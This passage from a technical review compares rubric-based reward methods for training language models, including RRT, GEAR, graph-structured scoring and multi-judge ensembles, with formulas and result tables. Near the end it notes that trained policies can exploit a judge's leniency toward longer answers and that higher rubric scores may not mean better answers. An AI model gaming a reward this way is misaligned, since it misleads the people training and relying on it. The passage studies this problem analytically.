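where $G_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side always rises with $z$, and it is the same function for every response to the prompt. A response therefore has a higher quality than another whenever its left-hand side is larger, and the left-hand side is a sum of verdicts weighted by discrimination. The difficulties can change the distances between rewards but not their order.

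Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve instead. It looks almost the same, but its tails are thinner, so a surprising verdict counts for more. The following invented rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Each criterion has a discrimination of 1.

| Criteria met | Equal-weight sum | Quality, logistic curve | Quality, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
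| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 0.33 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 0.33 | −0.30 | −0.34 |

Among responses that meet two criteria, those that fail the easy one score lower than those that fail the hard one. Among responses that meet only one, those that pass the hard one score higher than those that pass the easy one. On real verdicts with equal discriminations, the normal curve separated 83% of the medical responses and 39% of the science responses that had tied on the number of criteria met.

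Penalizing a good response for failing an easy criterion seems sensible, since the failure may indicate a serious fault. Rewarding a weak response for an unexpected success is riskier because the judge may have made a mistake. The logistic curve limits the influence of any one verdict, but the normal curve does not. Under the normal curve, wrongly passing a poor response on a single hard criterion can therefore raise its reward considerably.

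### RRT in training

Yazdani and colleagues trained three models on four sets of rubrics, including RubricHub's medical and science sets. GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and testing. The scores below are the percentage of criteria met on held-out prompts, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Before training | Weighted sum | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 49.5 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
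| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

Qwen3.5-4B gained 1.7 points over the standard reward. On medical and science criteria that the untrained model failed at least half the time, it gained between 2.8 and 5.6 points. The researchers trained each policy only once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. A gain of 1.7 points in one model and almost none in the other two could easily be due to chance.

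RRT can also reduce the amount of judging. A criterion gives the most information when a response has about an even chance of meeting it, so the researchers used this to choose which criteria to judge next, much as an adaptive test chooses its questions. With half the criteria judged, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of its result under the standard reward with full judging, and judge requests per medical update fell from about 7,700 to 3,900. But RRT with a random half of the criteria scored only about 0.4 points lower, so most of the reduction didn't depend on choosing well. The selection rule also tends to skip criteria that nearly every response meets, which may include important safety criteria.

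One of the researchers' own checks casts doubt on how much the model adds to a simple count. They hid one verdict at a time and tried to predict which responses had met the hidden criterion. RRT and the plain average of the other verdicts both scored 65.8%, where chance is 50%. RRT predicted verdicts better when the researchers pooled different criteria, because it accounts for their difficulty, but this advantage may not help GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

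The likely reason is that the criteria in a rubric have little in common. Across the four sets, the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria for the same prompt was between 0.04 and 0.12. If one criterion requires the right dose and another requires a warning about side effects, a response can easily meet one without the other. A single hidden quality explained most of this small correlation.

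### Discounting credit that lacks a foundation

GEAR deals with a different weakness of sums. A response can earn credit for a detail that has little value unless the response also gets something more basic right. The researchers behind *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* arrange the criteria in a Bayes net in which an arrow runs from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. The judge's score for a criterion, between 0 and 1, serves as an initial probability that the response meets it. GEAR then adjusts that probability:

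$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, and the product runs over its prerequisites $j$. The factor for each prerequisite uses $q_j$, the adjusted probability that the response meets it, and $\lambda_{ji}$, the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if the response doesn't. The reward is the usual weighted sum with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

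Suppose a heart-attack rubric gives credit for explaining why the user shouldn't drive to hospital, and that this depends on recognizing the danger. The judge gives the explanation 0.9 but gives recognition only 0.3. With a retention factor of 0.2, the adjusted probability is

$$0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.396$$

so the response earns less than half the credit that a weighted sum would give it. If the judge had given recognition 0.95, the explanation would have kept nearly all its credit, at 0.864.

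The retention factor is 0.2 for strong prerequisites, 0.6 for weak ones, and 0 for activation links, which connect a criterion to the condition under which it applies. Before training, a language model, Qwen3-8B, draws the links from the prompt and the rubric without seeing any responses. Two human annotators checked 180 links and considered 91.7% of them valid. They didn't look for links that the model had missed.

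Activation links can backfire when the condition is a fact about the user. One example in the graph-building instructions penalizes recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy only if the response "Mentions the patient is pregnant". Suppose the judge assigns a 95% probability that a response recommends such a drug and a 5% probability that it mentions the pregnancy. The adjusted probability of the fault is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so a response that overlooks the pregnancy receives almost no penalty. Designers using ECD would record the pregnancy in the task model as a feature of the prompt, and the penalty would apply to any response that recommends the drug.

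### GEAR in training

The researchers compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with hard gating, which uses the same links but removes all credit for a criterion if the response fails its prerequisite. They trained two models on three benchmarks: HealthBench, WritingBench for long-form writing, and PLawBench for analyzing legal cases. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 points between runs.

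| Model and benchmark | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

These gains are much larger and more consistent than RRT's, though PLawBench had only 50 test cases. The scores come from Qwen3-32B, which was not used in training and applied each benchmark's own rubrics to held-out prompts. The researchers also rescored the policies with separate procedures for each benchmark, including HealthBench's official one with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GEAR's average advantage over the weighted sum was still between 5.4 and 6.3 points.

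A policy trained on a weighted sum did worse on ordinary rubric scores than one trained on something else, which is a little odd. A plausible explanation is that the training judge, the small Qwen3-8B, made many mistakes. When a judge credits an advanced point in a response that lacks the basics, the credit is fairly likely to be wrong, so discounting it makes the reward more accurate.

The placement of the links mattered more than the exact retention factors. With the same number of links between randomly chosen criteria, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the weighted sum. Squaring the retention factors, which makes the discounts stronger, lowered the average score across the benchmarks only from 72.6 to 71.6.

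Better wording could have produced much of the gain. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion and added up the verdicts as usual, the average score across both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. More than half the improvement therefore came from stating the dependencies, which designers using ECD would do anyway when they write the competency model and evidence rules.

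Hard gating did worse than a weighted sum in all six comparisons. The researchers suggest that hard gating discards deserved credit when the judge's scores are noisy. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of the deserved credit on dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an even stricter rule, which sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This prevents a response from earning points for everything except the crucial instruction. But if all the responses in a group fail, they all get zero, and GRPO can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless answer.

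*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also points out that adding up graded scores can give criteria unequal effects even when their weights are equal. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.05 to 0.95 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.7, the first adds three times as much reward. GEAR has the same weakness because it treats the judge's scores as probabilities, even though they may not be accurate probabilities. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid fixed weights between groups of criteria by training on one group at a time.

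### Scoring graphs and groups of judges

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph for scoring but doesn't train a policy with it. A language model turns the rubric into a small program before it sees any responses. For example, the program might average the scores for accuracy and completeness, then cap the result if the judge finds a safety problem. Compared with a flat weighted rule applied to the same verdicts, the graph raised exact agreement with reference scores by 0.36 to 5.79 points on four datasets.

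The researchers also compared the whole method with three existing scoring methods. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it beat all three on every dataset. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, they tested only one dataset, where it matched the reference scores exactly 36.1% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the best alternative.

For a reward, ranking responses correctly matters more than exact agreement, and the graph made little difference to the ranking. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was up to 0.01 higher than the flat rule's on three datasets and 0.02 lower on the fourth. These correlations mix responses to different prompts, so they only roughly indicate how well the graph would rank responses within a training group.

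A developer can also combine several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges on the same rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. The resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Averaging the marks of two judges produced a score of 0.307, lower than the better of the two produced alone.

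The researchers got a better result, 0.364, by giving more weight to the more confident judge and ignoring responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, the same method scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs. GPT-4o-mini was one of the training judges and also graded HealthBench, but the method still ranked first when a model from another company regraded the answers.

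The HealthBench result depended on the threshold for disagreement, which the researchers chose using 1,000 of the test prompts. With another pair of judges, ignoring 5% of responses gave a score of 0.330 on those prompts, ignoring 2% gave 0.273, and ignoring none gave 0.314. It's hard to see why ignoring 2% should do harm when ignoring 5% helps, so ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. This is another reason to be cautious about RRT's 1.7 points. The researchers also acknowledge a safety risk, which is that the method may discard a response precisely because one judge noticed a danger that the other missed.

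### How far these methods are from full ECD

RRT and GEAR each contain part of what an ECD measurement model would have.

| Feature | RRT | GEAR | Full ECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | One overall quality per response | Whether the response meets each criterion | Each skill in the competency model |
| What the links connect | Every criterion to the one quality | Criteria to other criteria | Criteria to skills, and skills to one another |
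| Where the numbers come from | A network predicts them and learns from new verdicts | Three preset factors | Expert judgement, updated with data |
| What happens to the author's weights | RRT ignores them | They set the value of each criterion | Designers decide how the skills combine |

RRT models only one hidden quality, so it can't represent a response that recognizes a heart attack but gives bad directions. Yazdani and colleagues leave rubrics with several qualities to future work. *SkillEval* (2026) shows what a model with several qualities might look like. It maps each benchmark question to the skills it requires and estimates a separate level for each skill, but it uses the estimates to profile finished models rather than as a reward.

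GEAR represents dependencies but has no variable for a skill, so it can't combine several pieces of evidence about the same skill. Suppose three criteria test recognition. The response meets two of them, but the judge gives the third 0.3, and the third is the prerequisite for the explanation about driving. GEAR cuts the credit for the explanation to 0.396, as before.

A model with a skill variable would first combine all three verdicts. If half of all responses show recognition, and each criterion is met by 75% of those that do and 25% of those that don't, the probability of recognition after two passes and one failure is 0.75. With that probability, GEAR's formula gives the explanation 0.9 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.72. One mistaken verdict would then distort the result much less.

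Neither method includes the earlier stages of ECD. The researchers took the prompts and criteria from existing datasets, and nobody checked whether the hidden quality in RRT corresponds to anything an expert would recognize as competence. RRT's discrimination parameter measures how closely a criterion follows the other criteria in the rubric, which may all share the same fault.

### Do higher rubric scores mean less misspecification?

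Meeting more of a rubric's criteria helps only as far as the rubric represents the intended competence. Two of RRT's four training sets came from RubricHub, where Mahmoud and colleagues had seen scores rise as the answers became less popular. Meeting 1.7 points more of those criteria could therefore make the answers better or worse.

RRT could even strengthen the bias of RubricHub's medical rubrics towards inclusion criteria. If longer answers meet more of the inclusion criteria and contain more false statements, the quality that RRT infers will be mainly thoroughness. Answers that rate higher on that quality would then be less likely to meet a criterion such as "contains no false statements". RRT doesn't allow negative discriminations, so fitting the verdicts would push that criterion's discrimination towards zero and give it less influence than its author intended.

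The answer lengths suggest that this may not have happened. The median answer was shorter with RRT than with the weighted sum for every model and dataset. For Qwen3.5-2B, median length grew by 22% on average with RRT and by 134% with the weighted sum, even though the two policies met almost the same share of criteria. Someone asking for medical advice might well prefer the shorter answers, and a rubric score wouldn't show that preference. But the researchers didn't compare the answers without a rubric or explain why RRT's were shorter.

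They also tested RRT with artificial judging errors. RRT preserved the correct training signal better than a simple count of criteria met when the errors affected only some criteria, but it did slightly worse in all 19 comparisons when the judge was too lenient towards longer answers. Policies are especially likely to exploit this leniency because they can always write longer answers.

Tests with different rubrics are more informative. On HealthBench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.9% after RRT training on RubricHub's medical prompts and 59.8% after training with the weighted sum. The gain is small, and each score again comes from one run.

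GEAR has stronger evidence, but its main tests used the same kind of rubric as its training. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. However, GEAR says this comparison measured how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether experts considered them factually correct. All of GEAR's tests could therefore have missed a dangerous omission from the rubric.

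The held-out physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would make a better test. Applying them to RRT and GEAR wouldn't require new training if their developers have kept the trained policies. Clinicians could also compare answers from the existing policies without seeing the rubrics, and a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a clear preference.
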